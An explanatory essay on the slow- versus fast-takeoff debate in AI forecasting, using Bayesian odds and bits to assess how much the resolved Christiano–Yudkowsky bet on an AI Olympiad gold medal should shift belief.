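# How much a few resolved AI milestones should shift belief between rival takeoff views

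## What the rival views claim and how evidence is weighed between them

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a limited effect on the world to transforming it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last and how much warning it will give. On the slow takeoff view, also called gradual or continuous, AI will have very large, visible effects for years before growth becomes explosive. On the fast takeoff view, also called hard or discontinuous, AI will go from modest effects to overwhelming capability in a short time.

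Nobody can yet check either view against a finished takeoff, so the debate relies on milestones, which are observable AI results that someone forecast or could have forecast. The best known is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who leans towards slow takeoff, made a bet on it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects a fast one.

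People's expectations about takeoff speed affect what they work on now. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post about the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reasoned that a slow takeoff leaves time to test systems somewhat below human level and to involve governments, and that many competing companies and states shape the outcome. In a fast takeoff, the safety theory has to be ready before anyone can test it, and whoever builds the first such system has most of the control. So the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more sense it makes to work on policy rather than on getting every technical detail right in advance.

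### How the dispute developed

The argument took its present shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson held that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding without displacing anyone. Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewriting its own algorithms would be a different kind of process. Christiano (2018) restated the gradual case in *Takeoff speeds*. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through that essay line by line, then argued with Christiano directly in a published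 exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Most readers now meet the contrast through *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of rapid self-improvement, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay forecasting decades of ordinary adoption.

Christiano argues that slightly worse versions of very powerful AI will come first, because they are easier to build, and that they would already change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky more or less accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. The Go program AlphaGo contained little that was new but still broke the trend in Go performance. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have not built spacecraft.

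Christiano responds to the chimpanzee case by arguing that evolution was never selecting for technology or science, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and will not leave such gains unused. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point, because if a few genetic changes added so many abilities at once, then designs with that property exist, and AI developers may find one whatever they are optimising for. His reply shows that a jump is possible, but does less to show that one is likely before weaker AI has spread through the economy, which is where the two men still disagree. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

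### How each side measures a takeoff

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing about 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Under this definition, a slow takeoff includes several years of growth well above today's rate before output first doubles in a year.

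The definition concerns the economy, not jumps in the technology, so a world can count as a fast takeoff even if AI output follows a smooth exponential. Suppose total output is the sum of human output, which stays flat at 1 unit, and AI output, which triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, and it takes the total from 2 units to 4. Over the preceding four years the total grew from 1.01 to 2, so this world is almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins at a total of 1.5, only 50% more than four years earlier, so the takeoff counts as fast.

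In 2008 Yudkowsky made a different claim, about "a fast, local increase in capability". Fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local meant inside one project rather than across the economy. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the locality. Ten days after that post, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the jump took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. His argument evidently depended more on locality than on how many weeks the jump took.

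In 2021 Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly, partly because regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from affecting output. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. Christiano's test is therefore fair, since the two men predict opposite results, but it provides little early evidence. On Yudkowsky's account the economy looks ordinary until the last moment, and it would also look ordinary before a slow takeoff got going.

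Tom Davidson, who built a quantitative model of takeoff while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures capability instead. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do 100%. A regulator who keeps a capable system off the market therefore does not lengthen this interval. Assuming that full automation becomes possible by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance to an interval under one year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten. He also gave figures for tasks within AI research alone, where he expected automation to begin earlier. Measuring takeoff by those tasks lowered the chance of an interval under one year from 25% to about 10%, even though his beliefs about the world had not changed.

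The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project forecasters behind *AI 2027*, uses another pair of endpoints. It measures takeoff from an "Automated Coder", an AI able to replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, to superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this interval lasts less than a year and a 60% chance that it lasts less than three.

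These measures do not line up well, as a two-year takeoff shows. It is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, so it counts as fast by that measure. It is only slightly shorter than Davidson's median. Whether it passes Christiano's test depends on how fast the economy grew in the years beforehand.

### Takeoff and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, while takeoff refers to how abruptly it arrives. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats the two as related but distinct, and forecasters separate them in practice. A simplified model published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, covers only the time until AI automates coding or AI research. It leaves out the period from then until superintelligence, which its author counts as takeoff. Starting from the output of his group's model, Lifland moved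 his median timeline back from late 2030 to mid-2032 but raised his probability of a takeoff lasting under one year from 26% to 30%.

All four combinations are coherent:

- **Short timeline, fast takeoff.** AI automates its own research within a few years and far exceeds human ability some months later.
- **Short timeline, slow takeoff.** Powerful AI arrives soon, but its effects build up over years. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a defence of this combination, which its authors think is probably what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has in mind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work.)
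- **Long timeline, fast takeoff.** Some essential insight stays missing for decades while life goes on much as usual, and then one project finds it.
- **Long timeline, slow takeoff.** Many inventions accumulate over decades, as in the Industrial Revolution, which was Hanson's comparison.

People who agree on when AI will reach a given capability can still disagree about how fast progress will be afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supposes that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and technology that would have taken humans centuries follows in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the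 change takes years because AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, including chips and factories. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe hold a third view, on which research goes modestly faster, or merely avoids slowing down, and no takeoff happens.

Coherent combinations of timeline and takeoff speed need not be equally likely, and people disagree even about whether slower takeoff goes with longer or shorter timelines. Cotra thinks it probably goes with longer ones. Christiano's definition of slow takeoff also favors this link, because if overwhelming AI is three years away and the economy is still growing at its usual rate, there is no time left for the four-year doubling the definition requires. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* links slower takeoff with shorter timelines. A common argument for this link is that a long wait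 lets computing hardware accumulate, and a new method could then exploit all of it at once.

The vocabulary adds some confusion. Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" holds only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that slow-takeoff views usually put the large effects at later calendar dates.

An AI result that comes years ahead of expectations is primarily evidence for short timelines. It is evidence about takeoff only if it was more likely under one of the two takeoff views than the other.

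### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

Odds express relative belief in two views. Someone who gives slow takeoff 60% and fast takeoff 20% holds odds of 3 to 1 for slow, whatever they think about the remaining 20%. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, write the rule for updating such odds as

$$\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)}$$

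Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the rival views and $e$ is the result. The first fraction is the prior odds, the relative probability of the views before the result. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one view divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. The rule comes from writing Bayes' theorem for each view, $P(H \mid e) = P(H)\,P(e \mid H)/P(e)$, and dividing one equation by the other. The overall probability of the result, $P(e)$, is hard to estimate, but it appears in both equations and cancels.

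Suppose a milestone is that an AI system deciphers a currently undeciphered ancient script by the end of next year, and that this is 10% likely on the slow view and 40% likely on the fast view. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 for fast takeoff, so an observer who started at even odds ends at 4 to 1, or an 80% probability of fast takeoff. The fast view gains this much even though its holders thought the event would probably not happen.

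The slow view gave a 90% chance that the script would still be unread at the deadline, and the fast view gave 60%. If that happens, the evidence favors slow takeoff by 3 to 2, and the same observer's belief in fast takeoff falls from 50% to 40%. Before the deadline, this observer sees a 25% chance of moving up to 80% and a 75% chance of moving down to 40%. These average out to the original 50%, and in general nobody can expect evidence to shift their belief in a particular direction on average.

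Two observers with very different priors can use the same likelihood ratio. Someone who began at 9 to 1 for slow takeoff moves to 9 to 4 after the decipherment and still thinks slow takeoff more likely. Joyce (2003), in *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem*, shows that when two people differ only in their prior probability for a hypothesis, their likelihood ratios agree even though their odds change by different amounts. So people can discuss how strongly a milestone counts as evidence without first settling the whole dispute, as long as they agree on what each view predicted.

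Evidence is often easier to count in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of two is one bit and a ratio of four is two bits. Ratios from independent results multiply, so their bits add. The decipherment gives 2 bits of evidence for fast takeoff, and a missed deadline gives about 0.6 of a bit for slow takeoff.

| Bits | Likelihood ratio | Belief that started at 50% | Belief that started at 10% |
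|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 78% |

The gap between 40% and 10% may come entirely from different views about when powerful AI will arrive, rather than from takeoff itself. Suppose that, under either kind of takeoff, the AI deciphers the script with probability 45% if powerful AI is near and 5% if it is far off. If people who expect fast takeoff put 7/8 on "near" and people who expect slow takeoff put 1/8 on it, their overall probabilities of success are exactly 40% and 10%. Success is then 9-to-1 evidence, a little over 3 bits, that powerful AI is near. An observer who agrees that fast takeoff and early arrival go together in this way should still move by 2 bits towards fast takeoff, but one who sees no link between them, or who already knows the date, should not move on takeoff at all.

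The ratio also compares only two views. If the two camps had given the decipherment 1% and 4%, the ratio would still be 4 to 1, even though the result would have surprised both badly. Cotra's third view is that AI gets very good at puzzles like this and no takeoff follows. If its holders gave the decipherment 80%, the other two camps gave it 10% and 40% as before, and an observer started with a third of their belief on each view, the observer would end with about 8% on slow takeoff, 31% on fast takeoff and 62% on no takeoff. Fast takeoff would then be four times as probable as slow takeoff, but slightly less probable than before the result.

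## How far one result moves the odds: the bet on an AI Olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a probability for the same event, an AI winning Olympiad gold. This is rare in the takeoff debate, and it lets anyone calculate the likelihood ratio from their forecasts. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, each worth seven points. The gold cutoff varies with the paper, but reaching it usually takes four or five complete solutions.

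### How the forecasts arose

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing online about whose expectations recent AI progress had borne out. Christiano wanted forecasts on record because otherwise they would both still be claiming in five years that events had gone their way. They had trouble finding a forecast they disagreed on until they reached theorem proving, where Yudkowsky suspected he was more optimistic. Christiano first thought an Olympiad gold medal was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised at all by startling headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

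Another participant mentioned that Metaculus, a site that aggregates forecasts, had the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky answered that his was "at least 16%". He later said, more or less, that he had doubled a forecast that looked silly to him. He had not got his number by studying theorem provers.

Christiano spent longer on his forecast. He went through the ten Olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining a very impressive theorem prover attempting each one. He could picture it reaching gold on two of them, while four looked tough but possible and four looked unlikely. He raised his forecast to 8% because he had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold, and because an AI would have several contests to try and needed only one favourable paper. He mainly doubted that machines could solve the hardest Olympiad problems, and he added a separate forecast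 of 4% for that.

In February 2022, OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two Olympiad problems. Christiano responded with a post setting the terms of the bet, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). An AI built before the contest had to reach gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, emailed him about it, and then treated his forecast as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI solving the hardest problem. The two had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make bold predictions of his own, but they found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

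### What each outcome was worth

The stake was credibility. If $Y$ is the view behind Yudkowsky's forecast and $C$ the view behind Christiano's, the two possible outcomes give these ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{gold} \mid Y)}{P(\text{gold} \mid C)} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad\qquad \frac{P(\text{no gold} \mid C)}{P(\text{no gold} \mid Y)} = \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 1.10$$

A gold medal is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's, and moves an observer who started at even odds to 67% for Yudkowsky's. The absence of a gold medal is about an eighth of a bit for Christiano's, and moves the same observer to only 52% for his. Cancelling one success would take nearly eight independent failures.

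The two forecasts differ by eight percentage points whether or not an AI wins gold, but the same gap moves the odds by different amounts. The forecasts for gold are 8% and 16%, so a gold medal doubles the odds in favor of the man who gave the higher figure. The forecasts for no gold are 92% and 84%, so that result raises the odds in favor of the other man by only about a tenth. Both men expected no gold, which is why that result can't favor either view by much. An observer who starts at even odds between them gives gold a 12% chance, so the larger shift is also the less likely one.

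Christiano noticed that this arrangement was generous to Yudkowsky. If Christiano had said one third and Yudkowsky two thirds, the result would have moved the odds by a factor of two whether AI won gold or not. At 8% and 16%, Yudkowsky would still gain a factor of two, or one bit, from a gold medal, but would lose only an eighth of a bit from a failure. By his own account, he was also much less likely to win at those odds. Christiano suggested that if Yudkowsky wanted more than a factor of two for a success, he should state a higher probability in advance and accept the larger loss if no gold medal came.

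A commenter on the post worked out the same asymmetry in play money. Yudkowsky and Christiano each start with 1,000 units and bet at odds of 9 to 1. For Yudkowsky to end with twice Christiano's total if an AI wins gold, Christiano has to stake 333 units against Yudkowsky's 37. Yudkowsky would then have 1,333 and Christiano 667. If no AI wins gold, Christiano ends with 1,037 and Yudkowsky with 963, a ratio of about 1.08.

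Before the result, the expected evidence from the bet was small. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the expected evidence in his favour was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 of a bit. If Christiano's 8% was right, the expected evidence in his favour was about 0.04 of a bit. A bet like this usually moves opinion very little, and occasionally by a moderate amount.

The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the lower number. With Christiano's earlier estimate of 4%, a gold medal would have shifted the odds by a factor of four, or two bits. He halved that estimate after spending some time with old exam papers, without any new developments in AI.

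### The updates Christiano announced

In the same post, Christiano said a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to roughly 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

He gave no likelihood ratios, but the percentages determine them. Going from 30% to 50% takes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Going from 25% to 40% takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a ratio of 2.

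Combined with his overall 8%, these ratios also determine how likely he must have thought gold was in each kind of world. Let $h$ be the chance of gold if takeoff will be hard and $s$ the chance if it will not. Then

$$0.3h + 0.7s = 0.08 \quad\text{and}\quad h = \tfrac{7}{3}s$$

which gives $h \approx 13\%$ and $s \approx 6\%$. The same calculation works for transformative AI, and it also gives the small downward revision that a failure should have produced, which Christiano did not state.

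| Christiano's belief | Before | After gold | Ratio | Chance of gold if true | Chance of gold if false | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 13% | 6% | 28% |
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2 | 13% | 6% | 24% |

These numbers look coherent, but they add no evidence beyond the factor of two between the forecasters, because all of them come from the same medal. The factor of two compares two people's forecasts, while the 2.3 compares two kinds of future as one of those people sees them. Whether a medal really bears on takeoff in that way is a separate question.

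Christiano said his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction" if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so the 50% and 40% are best read as upper limits, though he did not say how much lower he would go. A silver or bronze medal, which he thought much more likely, would not have changed his view at all.

### Discounting a few hours' thought

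The post originally recommended that observers who had trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold medal. One commenter thought this far too strong and proposed a factor of 1.05 for gold and 1.005 for no gold. A factor of 1.05 would raise Yudkowsky's weight from 50% to just over 51%. The commenter's main reason was that neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would also have updated more on a medal in 2022 than on one in 2025, a difference that a yes-or-no question doesn't capture.

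Christiano largely agreed. He replied that a factor of two is right for someone choosing between two sources of forecasts purely on their record, but that people want to know whose picture of AI is correct. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, and people also have other evidence about both men, which overlaps with the evidence from the bet. He moved the recommendation to a footnote and added that "it would be reasonable to just not update much one way or the other".

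A simple model shows how far apart 2 and 1.05 are. Suppose that a fraction $w$ of each forecast reflected the man's general view of AI, and that the rest was accident that would have left either of them at 12%. The ratio for a gold medal is then

$$\frac{0.12 + 0.04w}{0.12 - 0.04w}$$

If $w$ is 1, the ratio is 2. If $w$ is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4, which raises an observer's belief from 50% to 58%. A ratio of 1.05 requires a $w$ of about 0.07, so the commenter was in effect treating the forecasts as more than 90% accidental.

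That seems too dismissive. Doubling a Metaculus figure is crude, but it expresses Yudkowsky's general belief that forecasters are too confident about what will not happen. But Christiano's number doubled within days for reasons unrelated to AI. He had been at the Olympiad in 2008, and he later called his early figures a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. A ratio between 1.2 and 1.5 corresponds to a $w$ of roughly a quarter to three fifths and is easier to defend than either extreme.

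### How the bet was settled

Traders on the play-money site Manifold followed the bet through a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In January 2025 they argued about whether a new OpenAI model could settle the bet by reaching gold on the 2024 exam, and Christiano replied on the market's page that he would judge only on the 2025 contest.

Shortly before that contest, he posted detailed criteria. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and solve enough of them, with no partial credit. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one per problem to submit. Companies could grade their own proofs if the result looked defensible. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but if a hundred companies each tried separately, one success would be enough.

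The original wording was ambiguous on one point. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might include an attempt on the July problems in November, for example. Christiano said he would have given that looser version 10%. Yudkowsky's figure was 16%, so the ratio is 1.6 and the evidence is about 0.7 of a bit.

The ambiguity did not matter. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental large language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold cutoff. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong thread from that month, the model worked under contest time limits without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof. The following Monday Google announced the same score, on the same five problems, for a version of its Gemini model. The Olympiad's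 own coordinators graded Google's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reported in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such scores depend heavily on the conditions. A team of students would do much better with more time, reworded questions, or a leader who submits only the best of six answers and withdraws quietly if all six are poor. Christiano's criteria dealt with most of this, though they still allowed companies to try, fail and stay silent. The Manifold market later resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

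### The hardest problem

Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem did better. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing each paper, but thought it better to commit to a rule. The rule was to use problem 6, but to switch to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

This second exception applied in 2024. That summer AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes machine-checkable proofs, solved three problems, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they earned a silver-medal score. AlphaProof's most impressive solution was to problem 6, a functional equation, which counts as algebra. But problem 3 was combinatorics, so it was the hardest problem under Christiano's rule, and DeepMind's systems solved neither of that year's combinatorics problems. The wording therefore excluded the solution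 to problem 6. The time limit also excluded it, because the system had taken days, as a trader noted on the Manifold page.

Christiano had written this clause two years earlier for a stated reason, though it might look like an escape clause. He expected functional equations to be among the easier problems for a machine and improvised combinatorics to be among the hardest, and AlphaProof's results fit that expectation well.

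In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the normal rule applied and problem 6 counted as the hardest. No AI solved it. AI has since gone far beyond Olympiad problems, but the bet ended with the 2025 contest.

Mowshowitz thought the outcome less clear-cut than the medal suggests, since much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. Christiano was right about that problem, but this is very little evidence for his view. Yudkowsky gave no probability for it, so we can't calculate the likelihood ratio. If he had said 8%, twice Christiano's 4%, a failure to solve it would have favored Christiano's view by a ratio of 0.96/0.92, or about 0.06 bits.

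It makes more difference if both results are treated as one outcome, a gold medal with problem 6 unsolved. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said that if an AI won gold, it had perhaps a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might put this at 50%. On those figures, the probability of gold without solving all six was 0.08 × 0.8 = 6.4% for Christiano and 0.16 × 0.5 = 8% for Yudkowsky. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, which is about a third of a bit of evidence. Yudkowsky never confirmed the 50%, so this calculation only shows how sensitive the ratio is to an estimate he didn't give.

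The 4% estimate was shaky. Commenters on the bet post pointed out that a problem can be very hard for people and easy for a program, and one thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem, as defined, than to win gold. Christiano estimated that there might be a 10% chance that the hardest problem in one of the four years would be a three-variable inequality, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. He admitted that this case alone comes to more than 4%.

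The most accurate comment on the bet's terms came from a former Olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest. He argued that winning gold was much easier for an AI than solving the hardest problem. On the 2015 exam, he said, a dedicated program might score 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025 two AI systems scored 35 and failed problem 6, which was again combinatorics, although they were general language models rather than the dedicated program he had in mind.

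### What the five solved problems showed

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the medal revealed little about new AI capabilities. The argument starts from difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, Chen rated the first five problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth 50, a level he calls brutal. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had reached 50.

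AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the first five. In May 2025 Google reported that a Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when testers gave it four tries and a procedure for choosing among its own drafts. So the medal showed that the hardest problems AI could solve were somewhere between medium and brutal, which people following the subject already knew. By the same argument, failing problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

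Epoch AI also read the proofs. Problem 3 can be solved by trying the obvious substitutions, and the models did roughly what people do. On problem 1, the easiest for people, a human can see that removing one line along the side of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this, possibly because they lack spatial intuition.

Epoch AI did see the models' reliability as new. The models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. The proofs were in ordinary language, so no program could check the steps automatically.

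This argument implies that the medal provided less new information in July 2025. It does not show that AI mathematics had progressed slowly since the bet, because the earlier systems in the comparison were only weeks or months old. The argument also matters for the bet because Christiano had said that most of his probability of gold came from the chance of an easy paper. Suppose that easy papers accounted for three quarters of his 8% and half of Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano's probability of gold on an easy paper would then be 6% and Yudkowsky's 8%, a ratio of 1.3. For gold on an ordinary paper, the probabilities would be 2% and 8%, a ratio of 4. The factor of two averages over these cases, and the 2025 paper looks more like the easy one.

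### News on the day and news since 2022

Someone who had paid no attention to AI mathematics since February 2022 should have made the whole update in July 2025. Most people interested in the bet had seen other results in between and had presumably already made part of the update. The price on Manifold roughly indicates how much.

An observer who starts at even odds between the two forecasts gives gold a 12% chance. If they later adopt the market price $p$ as their probability of gold, and the intervening news mattered to the choice between the forecasts only by making gold more or less likely, their belief in Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's is $0.667p + 0.477(1-p)$. Here 0.667 is the belief after a gold medal and 0.477 the belief after none.

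| Moment | Probability of gold | Belief in Yudkowsky's forecast | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022, average of the two forecasts | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| July 2024, after DeepMind's silver-medal score | 69% | 61% | 0.6 |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | 63% | 0.8 |
| July 2025, just before OpenAI's announcement | about 40% | 55% | 0.3 |
| Just after it | 93% | 65% | 0.9 |
| Resolution | 100% | 67% | 1 |

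This observer got about 0.7 of a bit around the announcement, because the price had fallen by half since the spring. If the medal had come while the price was 82%, the announcement would have added only 0.2 of a bit, but the total would still be one bit.

Some of the surprise in July came from uncertainty about things other than ability. The market price also had to account for the chance that the exam would be hard, or that a company would prefer a better score to a result within the time limit, a risk one trader had raised on the Manifold page in January. So the medal could surprise traders even though Epoch AI found little new in the solutions.

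The market is a crude measure in any case. In early 2022, when the two men's forecasts were 8% and 16%, one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, so by this measure the chance of gold was about the same then as just before the announcement. By contrast, the median Metaculus forecast for the date of the first AI gold, as relayed by Mowshowitz, moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Most of that shift came within a year of the bet being fixed, long before any system was close to gold.

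People disagreed about whether the announcement was news. In the LessWrong thread, Cole Wyeth wrote that the headline result was obviously going to happen and was no update for anyone paying attention. Wyeth had bet on gold and made a small profit. Garrett Baker replied that expecting something eventually is different from expecting it now, from this company, and pointed to the market price.

The kind of system that won surprised even some people who expected a medal. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold before the contest. He gave only a 5% chance to a language model solving problem 3 or 6, or finding a qualitatively creative solution to any problem. Two language models then solved problem 3, though it was unusually easy. An OpenAI employee wrote that the result was "a surprise even to many researchers" at the company (quoted in Willison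 2025). Christiano had also expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year with a low cutoff. None of this changes the ratio for the bet, which covered gold by any method, but it is evidence on questions outside the bet.

### Forecasters who did better than both

Yudkowsky won the bet, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. One way to measure surprise is to take the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability someone gave to what happened. By this measure, the gold medal surprised Christiano by 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky by 2.6. Yudkowsky gained the difference of one bit, but both numbers are fairly large.

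A commenter on the bet post had put the chance at 30%. The medal raised the commenter's odds by a factor of 1.9 relative to Yudkowsky and 3.75 relative to Christiano. An observer who had trusted all three equally would have ended with about 15% of their trust in Christiano, 56% in the commenter and 30% in Yudkowsky, whose share falls slightly even though he won his bet.

When asked for the reasoning behind the 30%, the commenter said it was just an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. But higher numbers were not odd in early 2022. Another participant took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, and one believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet. He would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position, with his own forecast closer to 50%.

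## Whether a correct forecast supports the view behind it

The medal showed that Yudkowsky and the others who had given gold a higher chance than Christiano did were right to do so. But some of their reasons may have had nothing to do with takeoff.

The argument from the bet to fast takeoff is that a view of takeoff implies a forecast, the forecast comes true, and so the view gains support. Nobody disputes that the forecast came true, but the first step is weak because it requires gold to have been more likely if takeoff will be fast than if it will be slow. The bet established only that a man who expects fast takeoff gave gold a higher probability than a man who leans towards slow takeoff. Their forecasts could have come from their other beliefs, about mathematics, research budgets or exam papers, just as a doctor with a new theory of ageing could correctly forecast a bad flu season without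 the theory gaining any support.

Yudkowsky himself was not sure in 2021 that the slow view ruled out the event he was forecasting. He had said that an AI winning Olympiad gold in 2024 would not surprise him, and he asked Christiano whether it would go against Christiano's picture of AI at all. He could imagine Christiano replying that the published theorem provers had only 700 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and that of course a model with 70 billion might succeed.

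### What the bet did not test

Before the result was known, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the bet was mostly a "brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He also listed four larger issues on which he thought it had little bearing.

Success in theorem proving would do little to settle four issues between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The first was deep facts about intelligence. As far as Christiano could tell, both men were optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving, so the success of those methods would not favor either man's theory. The second was whether it is wise to extrapolate trends, and theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. The third was whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete for every improvement. Investment in theorem proving had been low, so a jump there would not contradict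 that claim. The fourth was whether investors will invest heavily in economically important areas of AI before takeoff, and theorem proving is not such an area.

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff depends on companies competing to make AI useful and so taking up each valuable gain early. A machine's success or failure on contest problems is a poor test of this, because hardly anyone pays to have those problems solved.

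Christiano had an interest in limiting how much a loss would count against his view. But he wrote the list three years before he lost, gave a reason for each item, and accepted in the same post that an AI reaching gold would call for a substantial update on takeoff. The better objection is that one of his reasons, that this was a neglected area of research, now looks weak. The systems that reached gold in 2025 were general language models from OpenAI and Google, which came from the most crowded and best-funded part of AI.

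Whether the medal tests continuity in crowded fields therefore depends on what counts as the field, an ambiguity that one critic of Christiano's model has called a general weakness of its predictions. The test hardly applies if the field is theorem proving, but it does apply if the field is large language models, where the relevant evidence would be a jump in ability rather than a medal. There is little evidence of a jump, since Epoch AI found that AI could already solve problems as hard as those five. On this wider definition, the way gold arrived fits smooth progress fairly well, even though Christiano, who expected smooth progress, lost the bet.

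### Auxiliary assumptions

Predicting a milestone from a takeoff view requires further beliefs, called auxiliary assumptions. To estimate the probability of Olympiad gold from either view, a forecaster must make assumptions about how hard such problems are for machines, how much companies will spend on the attempt, and how often the exam is easy.

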